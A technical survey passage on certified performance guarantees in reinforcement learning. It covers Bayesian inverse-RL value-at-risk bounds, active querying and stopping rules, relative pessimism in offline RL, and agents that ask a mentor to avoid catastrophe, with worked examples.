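The learner starts from a prior distribution over the weights, here a uniform one, and updates it with the demonstrations. It assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that in state s it takes action a with probability proportional to e^{c·Q*_R(s, a)}. Q*_R(s, a) is the return from taking a and then following the best policy for R. If c = 0 the expert acts at random, and as c grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The updated distribution is the posterior. The method then has three steps:

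1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, find the best policy and compute the learner's loss.
3. Sort the losses and report one near the top of the list.

The aim is to bound the value-at-risk of the loss. At level α, this is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with posterior probability at least α. For α = 0.95, the posterior probability that the loss exceeds this number is at most 5%.

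### Which loss to report

With 100 samples, the 95th smallest loss is an obvious estimate of the 0.95 quantile, but it is too low about 62% of the time. Brown and Niekum therefore choose a loss further up the list. The 99th smallest is too low only if at least 99 of the samples lie below the quantile. Each independent sample does so with probability 0.95, so the chance of this is

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.006 + 0.031 = 0.037

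The 99th smallest loss is therefore an upper bound on the quantile with about 96% confidence. The 98th would give only 88%.

The paper's formula for the position in the list is k = ⌈Nα + z·√(Nα(1−α)) − ½⌉, where z = 1.645 for 95% confidence. For N = 100 this is 95 + 3.58 − 0.5 = 98.08, which rounds up to 99. The formula uses a normal approximation, so it can be one place too low. In their grid experiments, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 sampling steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th of the rest, which left about 495 samples. For that many samples, the formula gives the 478th smallest loss, which has an exact confidence of 93.8%, while the 479th has 96.2%.

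Correlation between samples is a bigger problem. The Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler produces each reward by slightly changing the previous one, so neighbouring samples are alike. If 100 samples consisted of 20 different rewards repeated five times each, the 99th smallest loss would be the largest of 20 independent values, and the confidence would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Keeping only every 20th sample reduces the correlation, but the formula does not account for any that remains.

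Even with independent samples, the 96% covers only the error from drawing a finite number of them. The 0.95 is a probability under the posterior, so it is only as reliable as the prior and the model of the expert.

### How much tighter the bound is

Brown and Niekum compare their method with a worst-case bound based on feature matching. If the expert is optimal, the loss cannot exceed the largest difference between the expert's and the learner's discounted totals for any one feature. This bound covers every possible set of weights, including those under which the expert's actions would make no sense.

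They tested both bounds on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight kinds of terrain and γ = 0.9. Across a range of learner policies, the posterior bound was often four times tighter. After nine demonstrations, it was a true upper bound in over 95% of grids, even for poor policies that differed from the optimal one in more than three-quarters of the states. After one demonstration, only the more cautious 0.99 version was reliable for such policies.

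Brown and Niekum's second comparison was with Syed and Schapire's bound, which is calculated from the number of demonstrations. The 0.95 posterior bound exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it was a valid upper bound 98% of the time. Syed and Schapire's bound was 142.6 after one demonstration and 47.5 after nine. Brown and Niekum report that it would take 23,146 demonstrations to reduce that bound to 0.94, although the formula in their appendix gives about 11,800 for eight features. No loss in these grids can exceed 10, so Syed and Schapire's bound was uninformative after either one or nine demonstrations, and the posterior bound was hundreds of times tighter.

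In a driving simulator, the two methods had to rank three policies after one demonstration of safe driving. The demonstrator changed lanes at random but hit nothing.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 0.95 posterior bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because its lane use differs most from the demonstrator's. The posterior bound takes into account that the demonstrator kept steering around cars, and it ranks the policies correctly.

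### Choosing which states to ask about

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the same calculation to choose which states to query the expert about. Its algorithm, ActiveVaR, computes the value-at-risk of the loss separately for each starting state. It queries the expert for an action in the state with the highest value-at-risk, updates the posterior, and repeats until the highest value-at-risk falls below a chosen tolerance.

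In a grid with few informative states, random questioning needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst actual loss below 0.01. The learner can also show the expert a stretch of its own behaviour and ask which parts were bad. An earlier method that looks for the most informative stretch learned more from each question than ActiveVaR, but took 866 seconds to choose a question, compared with 0.01 seconds. In a table-setting task, a robot learned where to place a vase or a spoon by asking about the arrangement with the highest value-at-risk out of 50 random ones. It made smaller errors than with random questions, although the loss here was distance from the right spot, not return.

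The riskiest starting state is not always the best one to query. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. In the first, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state, where one action earns 10 and the other −10. The learner does not know which action earns which reward in either state. With γ = 0.9, its loss could be as high as 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If episodes start equally often in each state, this reduces the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas querying the second state would have reduced it to 1.

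### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

A stopping rule needs a tolerance that people can interpret, but a loss of 0.3 means little when the weights have an arbitrary scale. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the loss by the difference in return between the optimal policy and one that acts at random. If the optimal policy has a return of 10, the random one 4 and the learner 9.4, the normalised loss is 0.1. The learner stops asking for demonstrations once the upper bound on the 0.95 value-at-risk of the normalised loss is at or below a threshold. It makes this decision before deployment, whereas the rule of Goel and colleagues is for stopping in the middle of an episode.

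They tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 on a grid, a driving task, a lunar lander and a navigation task with a lava pit. They compared the new rule with one that stopped when the learned policy no longer changed and another that stopped when the policy matched a held-out set of demonstrations. In the grid and driving tasks, the new rule's F1 score, which falls when the learner stops too early or too late, was close to its maximum of 1. The new rule also needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The rule based on policy changes needed slightly fewer still, but it often stopped too early, because several similar demonstrations in a row can leave a bad policy unchanged. Letting the learner choose the states with ActiveVaR reduced the number of demonstrations by about a further 13%.

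For a threshold of 0.1, Abbeel and Ng's formula would require about 1.6 million demonstrations, and Syed and Schapire's about 3.7 million. Eleven volunteers taught the learner in the grid and driving tasks, with a threshold of 0.3. They had to demonstrate 22% of the states in the grid task and 25% in the driving task, compared with 45% to 69% under the other rules. They rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

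The learner checks its bound after every demonstration, but the 95% sampling confidence applies to a single check. If the true value-at-risk stayed just above the threshold for ten checks with independent samples, the chance of stopping too early could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The learner could avoid this by drawing more samples or using a stricter confidence level for each check.

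Bajgar, Gould and colleagues use a similar target: the posterior probability that the loss is at most ε must be at least 1−δ. Their algorithm asks about the states that should reveal most about whether the learner's action is costly. They prove that the expected number of single-state questions is at most

4 ln 3 · |S|² · |A|³ · (|A|−1)⁴ / (δ · (1 − e^{−β(1−γ)ε})²)

for |S| states and |A| actions, where β plays the role of c. When β(1−γ)ε is small, the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion. In tests on a 10 × 10 grid, a version that gives more weight to the states the learner visits often met the target within 50 questions. On smaller grids where episodes could start anywhere, ActiveVaR did about as well as the new method.

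### Planning under every sampled reward

Both the sampling and the loss calculation require the best policy for each candidate reward. A run of 10,000 sampling steps involves solving 10,000 planning problems, although each can start from the previous solution. An approximate planner may miss the best policy and underestimate J_R(π*_R), which makes the computed loss too small and the certificate too optimistic.

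Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this work by sampling Q-values instead of rewards. The reward then follows in one step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ · E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

The best return from a state is simply its largest sampled Q-value.

This sampler is still limited to small problems. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to approximate the posterior over Q-values, and they apply the method to Atari games from raw pixels. On 100 random grids, its 90% intervals for the reward contained the true value in 90% of states. The intervals from AVRIL, an older approximation, contained it in only 52%, and a loss bound based on such an overconfident posterior could easily be too low.

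The new approximation is less accurate in the tail, which value-at-risk depends on. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues computed policies meant to do well in the worst 10% of cases. The average return in those cases was 49.7 with the network and 62.1 with the slower sampler, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100 under the true reward. In Lunar Lander, where the slower sampler is impractical, the network still learned much faster with ActiveVaR than with random questions.

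### What the prior leaves out

Demonstrations that never go near a hazard reveal little about how bad it is, so the posterior for its reward stays close to the prior. Like the worst-case bounds, the certificate can fail if the true reward lies outside the assumed class.

Value-at-risk also does not depend on the size of losses beyond its quantile. Suppose the posterior gives a 97% chance of no loss and a 3% chance of a loss of 1,000. The 0.95 value-at-risk is 0, although the expected loss is 30 and the average over the worst 5% of cases is 600. Brown and Niekum note that their method could use this average, the conditional value-at-risk, instead.

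Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use no prior in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They let the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates, and prove that the learner's loss shrinks roughly as 1/n over n rounds. Their confidence region for the reward weights is valid only after enough initial data, and the amount needed depends on the true reward. They can compute a loose substitute for this amount that does not depend on the true reward. Their theorems also assume that the expert is optimal, apart from a known degree of randomness.

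### A confident certificate from a mistaken expert

An expert's random mistakes do limited harm if the learner allows for them. When Brown and Niekum made the expert act at random 20% of the time, values of c between 1 and 10 gave accurate bounds. With c = 50, the learner treated mistakes as deliberate choices, and its bounds were often below the true loss. Trinh and colleagues found that the rate of premature stopping stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

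The situation is different when an expert always makes the same mistake. Suppose a driver chooses between gravel and tarmac at every step, and the choice affects only that step's reward. The learner initially considers two reward functions equally likely: one gives 1 for gravel and 0 for tarmac, and the other gives the reverse. The second function is the true one, but the driver trusts a map with the two surfaces swapped and takes gravel every time.

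With c = 2, each choice of gravel multiplies the odds in favour of the gravel reward by e², or about 7.4. After choices at five different junctions, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. The learner also takes gravel, and draws 100 rewards to compute its bound. The chance that any of them favours tarmac is less than 0.5%, so the learner almost certainly reports a loss of 0. With γ = 0.9, the true loss is 10, the largest possible. More demonstrations only make the learner more confident. A smaller c delays the error but does not prevent it. With c = 0.1, the odds reach the same level after 100 junctions.

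The value gap in this example is zero, because the learner does exactly what the expert does. The certificate is wrong because it compares the learner with the optimal policy, and the learner has inferred the wrong reward. Villin and colleagues extend their bounds to imperfect experts by adding an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality, but a learner that sees only gravel cannot tell how suboptimal the expert is.

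In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace the rationality model with a declared limit on each expert's shortfall and keep every reward under which no expert exceeds its limit. For two common kinds of estimator, one based on a rationality model and one on rankings, they construct data for which the estimator's error stays above a constant while their own method's error is arbitrarily small.

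If the designer in the map example declares that the driver may fall short by up to 10, both rewards remain possible and the worst-case loss from taking gravel is 10. A limit of 5 rules out the true reward, and the learner again reports a loss of 0. The limit, like the threshold τ for a good-enough expert, has to come from outside the demonstrations.

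## Guarantees of doing at least as well as a reference policy

A hospital that already has a safe way of lifting patients might ask only that a new policy do no worse than the current one, whereas Brown and Niekum's certificates compare the new policy with an optimal one. This one-sided guarantee requires J(π) ≥ J(π_ref), perhaps up to a small tolerance, where π_ref is the reference policy.

A learner that must guarantee a return at least as high as a reference policy's often has a log of that policy's rewards, but the log provides less information about policies that act differently. The learner has to decide whether a change is an improvement while it is unsure of both the reference policy's return and the new policy's return.

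### Relative pessimism

Suppose a few noisy rewards are consistent with two reward models for a single decision. Under the first, the reference action is worth 0.9 and an alternative is worth 0.8. Under the second, they are worth 0.2 and 0.3. Absolute pessimism maximises the worst-case J(π), which is 0.2 for the reference action and 0.3 for the alternative, so the learner picks the alternative. If the first model is true, the learner does 0.1 worse than the reference.

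*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposes relative pessimism, which maximises the worst case of J(π) − J(π_ref). The alternative's margin over the reference is −0.1 under the first model and +0.1 under the second, so its worst case is −0.1. The reference's margin over itself is 0 under both, so the learner keeps the reference. FREEHAND's reference term has the same effect for rewards learned from preferences.

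A third criterion is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from whichever action is best under each model. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an example in which this criterion and absolute pessimism lead to different choices, and randomising between two actions halves the regret. The same happens here:

| Policy | Lowest return | Lowest margin over the reference | Largest regret |
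|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Alternative | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fair coin toss between them | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Each policy is the best of the three by one criterion, but only the reference is sure not to fall below the reference.

The reference is always a safe fallback, by the same argument as for FREEHAND. Let ℳ be the set of models the learner considers possible, J_m(π) the return of π under model m, and π̂ the policy that relative pessimism selects. Then

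J(π̂) − J(π_ref) ≥ min over m in ℳ of [J_m(π̂) − J_m(π_ref)]

≥ min over m in ℳ of [J_m(π_ref) − J_m(π_ref)] = 0

The first line requires the true model to be in ℳ. The second requires π_ref to be among the policies the learner may choose, so that π̂'s worst case is at least as good as π_ref's. Adding more models to ℳ makes improvements harder to find but never breaks the guarantee, which can fail only if the true model is left out. A learner that considered only the second model in the example would switch to the alternative and lose 0.1 if the first model were true.

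As in preference learning, absolute pessimism guarantees only that the learner's shortfall from any comparator is at most the amount by which it underestimates that comparator's return. In the example, this bound allows a shortfall of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from the reference. Most of this uncertainty affects both actions equally, so it cancels when the learner compares them under the same model.

### An algorithm for recorded data

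Cheng and colleagues apply relative pessimism to recordings of states, actions, rewards and next states that π_ref produced. Their algorithm, ATAC, starts from the expert-states form of the performance difference lemma, with π_ref as the expert. The lemma expresses the margin J(π) − J(π_ref) through the learner's value function Q^π, which the learner does not know. ATAC therefore trains two components against each other:

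1. A critic searches a class of candidate value functions for one that makes the learner look bad beside the reference. It adds a penalty, with weight λ, for disagreeing with the recorded rewards and transitions.
2. The learner changes its policy to increase its margin over the reference under the critic's function.

The true Q^π incurs no penalty, so the margin under the critic's function never exceeds the true margin if the critic's class contains Q^π. The margin of π_ref itself is zero under every function. The guarantee therefore holds for every λ ≥ 0 with unlimited data.

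At λ = 0, the critic does not depend on the rewards. If its class is rich enough, every departure from the reference looks harmful under some function in the class, and ATAC becomes a form of imitation. Absolute pessimism does not reduce to imitation in this way, because without the penalty the critic can give every policy the lowest value in its class, which leaves the learner no basis for choosing.

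For N recorded transitions, Cheng and colleagues prove that with high probability J(π_ref) − J(π) is at most a constant times

(V_max/(1−γ)) · √(D/N) + λ · V_max² · D / ((1−γ)N)

plus an error for imperfect optimisation. Here V_max is R_max/(1−γ), the largest possible return, and D is the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions times the number of candidate policies, divided by the allowed failure probability. With a million of each, a million transitions, R_max = 1 and 95% confidence, and ignoring the constant, the square-root term is 0.55 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is 55 out of a possible 100, because it contains two factors of the effective horizon.

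The bound contains no coverage coefficient, since the reference produced the data. To compete with a better policy, ATAC needs data covering that policy and a well-chosen λ. The error then shrinks only as 1/N^{1/3}.

In tests on simulated robots, ATAC often did much better than the reference policy that had collected the data. On one dataset from a hopping robot, the reference scored 14.9 and ATAC scored 102.5. On another, ATAC beat the reference for values of λ from 0.01 to 10, while a version with absolute pessimism did so only for a narrow range of values. Cheng and colleagues suggest that practitioners start at λ = 0 and raise it until performance drops, so that they never deploy a policy much worse than the current one.

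The guarantee failed on human demonstrations. On the "relocate" task, the demonstrators scored 86.1 and ATAC scored 0.1, even though the experimenters had tuned λ by testing policies in the simulator. None of the offline algorithms in the comparison beat the demonstrators on such data. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the human policy was not in the learner's class, because people's actions can depend on more than the current state. The second line of the proof requires the policy to be in that class.

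### A mentor who can take over

A learner that can't represent the reference policy may still be able to ask it for actions. A mentor is a reference policy, such as a human supervisor, that can choose an action when the learner asks. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns without resets in an environment where the next observation can depend on the entire history.

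The agent has a prior over a countable set of world-models, which predict observations and rewards, and another over possible mentor policies. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates both distributions and keeps the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models, and calls that value Y.
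3. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its current beliefs, and computes the value X of following that mentor policy in that world.
4. It asks the mentor to act if X > Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number, or if Y = 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Cohen and Hutter multiply values by 1−γ, so they lie between 0 and 1. If Z is uniform between 0 and 2, X = 0.8 and Y = 0.3, the agent has a 25% chance of asking. If X is 0.4 instead, the chance is 5%.

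Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the mentor's, if at all, tends to zero over time, as does the probability that the agent asks the mentor. The number of requests may still be unlimited. For example, if the probability of asking at step t were 1/t, the expected number of requests would grow without bound.

The proof assumes that the agent's two sets contain the true environment and the mentor's policy, each with positive prior weight. It also assumes a discount factor γ below 1 and rewards that all exceed some fixed positive number, so that the agent does not keep finding a worst-case value of zero. If the mentor's advantage stayed above some fixed amount forever, the agent would keep asking the mentor, and its models would come to accurately predict what follows the mentor's actions over one step, then two steps, and so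 on. The remaining advantage would then have to lie more than k steps ahead for every k, where it can be worth at most γᵏ. This bound approaches zero as k grows (with γ = 0.99, it is below 0.007 at k = 500), so no fixed advantage can last.

The result gives no rate of improvement. Cohen and Hutter note that finite regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps, which are situations the agent can't recover from. They compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current history onwards, so an agent that has wrecked its machine still matches any mentor who would have to continue with the wrecked machine.

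A separate theorem deals with such disasters. Take any event that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, and consider an altered model that agrees with the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can count against the altered model any more than against the true one. If β is close enough to 1, the altered model stays in the agent's set, so any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

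(1−β) / w_E

where w_E is the prior weight of the altered model. Nobody has to specify the event in advance.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w_E is one in a million, a 1% limit on this probability requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long period of mentor-led actions could first raise the weight of the true model, but this would raise the altered model's weight in the same proportion. If the altered model starts with a thousandth of the true model's weight, its weight can reach at most about 0.001, and β must still be 0.99999. The theorem also covers only events that have never happened, so a single crash by the mentor removes the protection against later crashes of that kind. The pessimism also discourages all unprecedented events, including good ones.

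### Keep asking or risk catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how rarely an agent can ask for help when it has only one chance to avoid disaster. The agent faces T situations in turn, and in each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action the mentor's own policy would take. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes it. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

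A risk of 0.1% per step, like the toy car's, usually ends in catastrophe within 1,000 steps, so a small average loss is not enough here. Plaut and colleagues therefore want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to tend to zero as T grows.

They assume local generalisation, meaning that the mentor's action for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Using it in a situation a distance x away changes the payoff by at most L·x. Even so, they prove that any agent's worst-case regret tends to 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. In the worst case, an agent must therefore keep asking at a steady rate or almost certainly fail, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

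To see why, suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. With L = 1, a wrong action adds 0.000025 to the risk on average, and the added risk falls to zero at the section's edges. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It makes about 450,000 mistakes and has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

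The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, local generalisation would make the risk from each mistake so small that the agent would have at least a 61% chance of surviving even if it were wrong every time.

The mentor in this construction follows an arbitrarily complicated policy. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic. For some classes, they also require that the situations are not too concentrated in small regions. Their algorithm combines two rules:

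- It keeps weights on a list of candidate policies, follows one drawn according to those weights, and asks at random from time to time to update them. This limits the number of mistakes.
- It asks whenever the mentor has not already given the proposed action in a nearby situation. This limits the cost of each mistake.

The algorithm's parameter ε sets the balance between asking and risk. The table shows the bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, for a million steps when L = 1 and each situation is a number between 0 and 1.

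| ε | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 (no guarantee) | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 11% |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 42% |

If ε shrinks at a suitable rate as T grows, both the total added risk and the share of questions tend to zero.

In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner buys advice only when a lower limit on its estimated benefit is at least the price. Suppose the estimate is 0.5, with a margin of error of 0.2, and the price is 0.4. The lower limit is 0.3, so the learner does not ask. The true benefit could be as high as 0.7, so the learner may miss a net gain of 0.3. In general, each missed gain is less than twice the margin of error. The learner rarely buys advice worth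 less than its price, but for a given estimate it asks less as its uncertainty grows, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent asks because a situation is unfamiliar. The paper states that its theorem does not bound the shortfall in overall return.

### When mistakes change every later state

Avoiding catastrophe doesn't by itself earn much reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with rewards and permanent mistakes. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, the agent starts with two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, the agent can't tell them apart, and it has only one attempt.

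They run the agent and the mentor separately for T steps from the same starting distribution, and define regret as the mentor's expected total undiscounted reward minus the agent's. If the agent ends up in Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven, its regret is therefore about T. Its shortfall would be zero under Cohen and Hutter's comparison, because the mentor could do no better starting from Hell.

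The new theorem makes the same kind of assumptions about the mentor's policy class and the spread of states. Local generalisation now applies to transitions: using the mentor's action from a state at distance x changes the distribution of the next state by at most L·x in total variation. Regret and the number of questions are then both of order

T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}

where n is the number of dimensions of the state, ignoring logarithms and factors for L, the policy class and the range of states. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per step and the share of questions tend to zero. The agent never needs to observe a reward.

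The proof adds up how much the agent's mistakes can shift its distribution of states away from the mentor's. A permanent mistake can reduce the reward by up to T, so the recoverability μ may take its maximum value. The agent compensates by making few mistakes, and only in states close to ones where the mentor took the same action. For one dimension and a million steps, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, each shifting the distribution by at most 0.001. The total shift is at most 0.032, which lowers the reward by at most 32,000 out of a possible million. The agent also asks roughly 32,000 questions.

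With ten dimensions, the same formula gives about 534,000 for both the lost reward and the number of questions. Each would fall to a tenth of T only when T reached 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, because the questions must cover the whole state space. They suggest that recordings made before the agent starts could reduce the number of questions.

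### Poor mentors, computation and missing models

A guarantee of doing at least as well as a reference policy is weak when that policy is poor. A mentor with a 0.1% risk of failure at each step has less than a one-in-20,000 chance of surviving 10,000 steps, so an agent that fails immediately has almost no regret relative to that mentor. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor. Their bounds include rates, so they also limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe when the mentor will eventually fail.

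A one-sided guarantee also allows the agent to outperform the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½. In the long run, their agent takes the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. They expect larger improvements over human mentors, arguing informally that people often fail to exploit patterns that their observations make 99% certain. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy's 2019 agent approaches the best possible return if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, though the theorem requires finitely many states and hypotheses.

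Computation is a harder problem. Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only for very simple sets of models, and they hope that approximations will keep its properties. ATAC's theory requires an optimisation routine that Cheng and colleagues know to be efficient only for linear value functions and a matching class of policies. Jiang and Xie describe a related absolute-pessimism method in which finding the worst-case linear value function is a convex quadratic programme, which computers can solve efficiently. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 algorithm needs a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class. For a class of dimension 10 and a million steps, the standard upper bound on the list's length is about 10⁷⁶. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but point to techniques that avoid writing out the list.

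Making the computation easier usually means considering fewer models, which makes the true one more likely to be missing. Cohen and Hutter can include every computable world-model, so their assumption about the environment is mild, but the resulting agent is intractable. Plaut and colleagues avoid a prior over environments. Their agent does not need to know L, but it must know a class that contains the mentor's policy and be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones. Those distances have to reflect what matters for safety. For example, if the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm must count as far apart. The 2025 paper treats reliable detection of unfamiliar states as an open problem, and leaves to future work the case where the agent cannot see the whole state.
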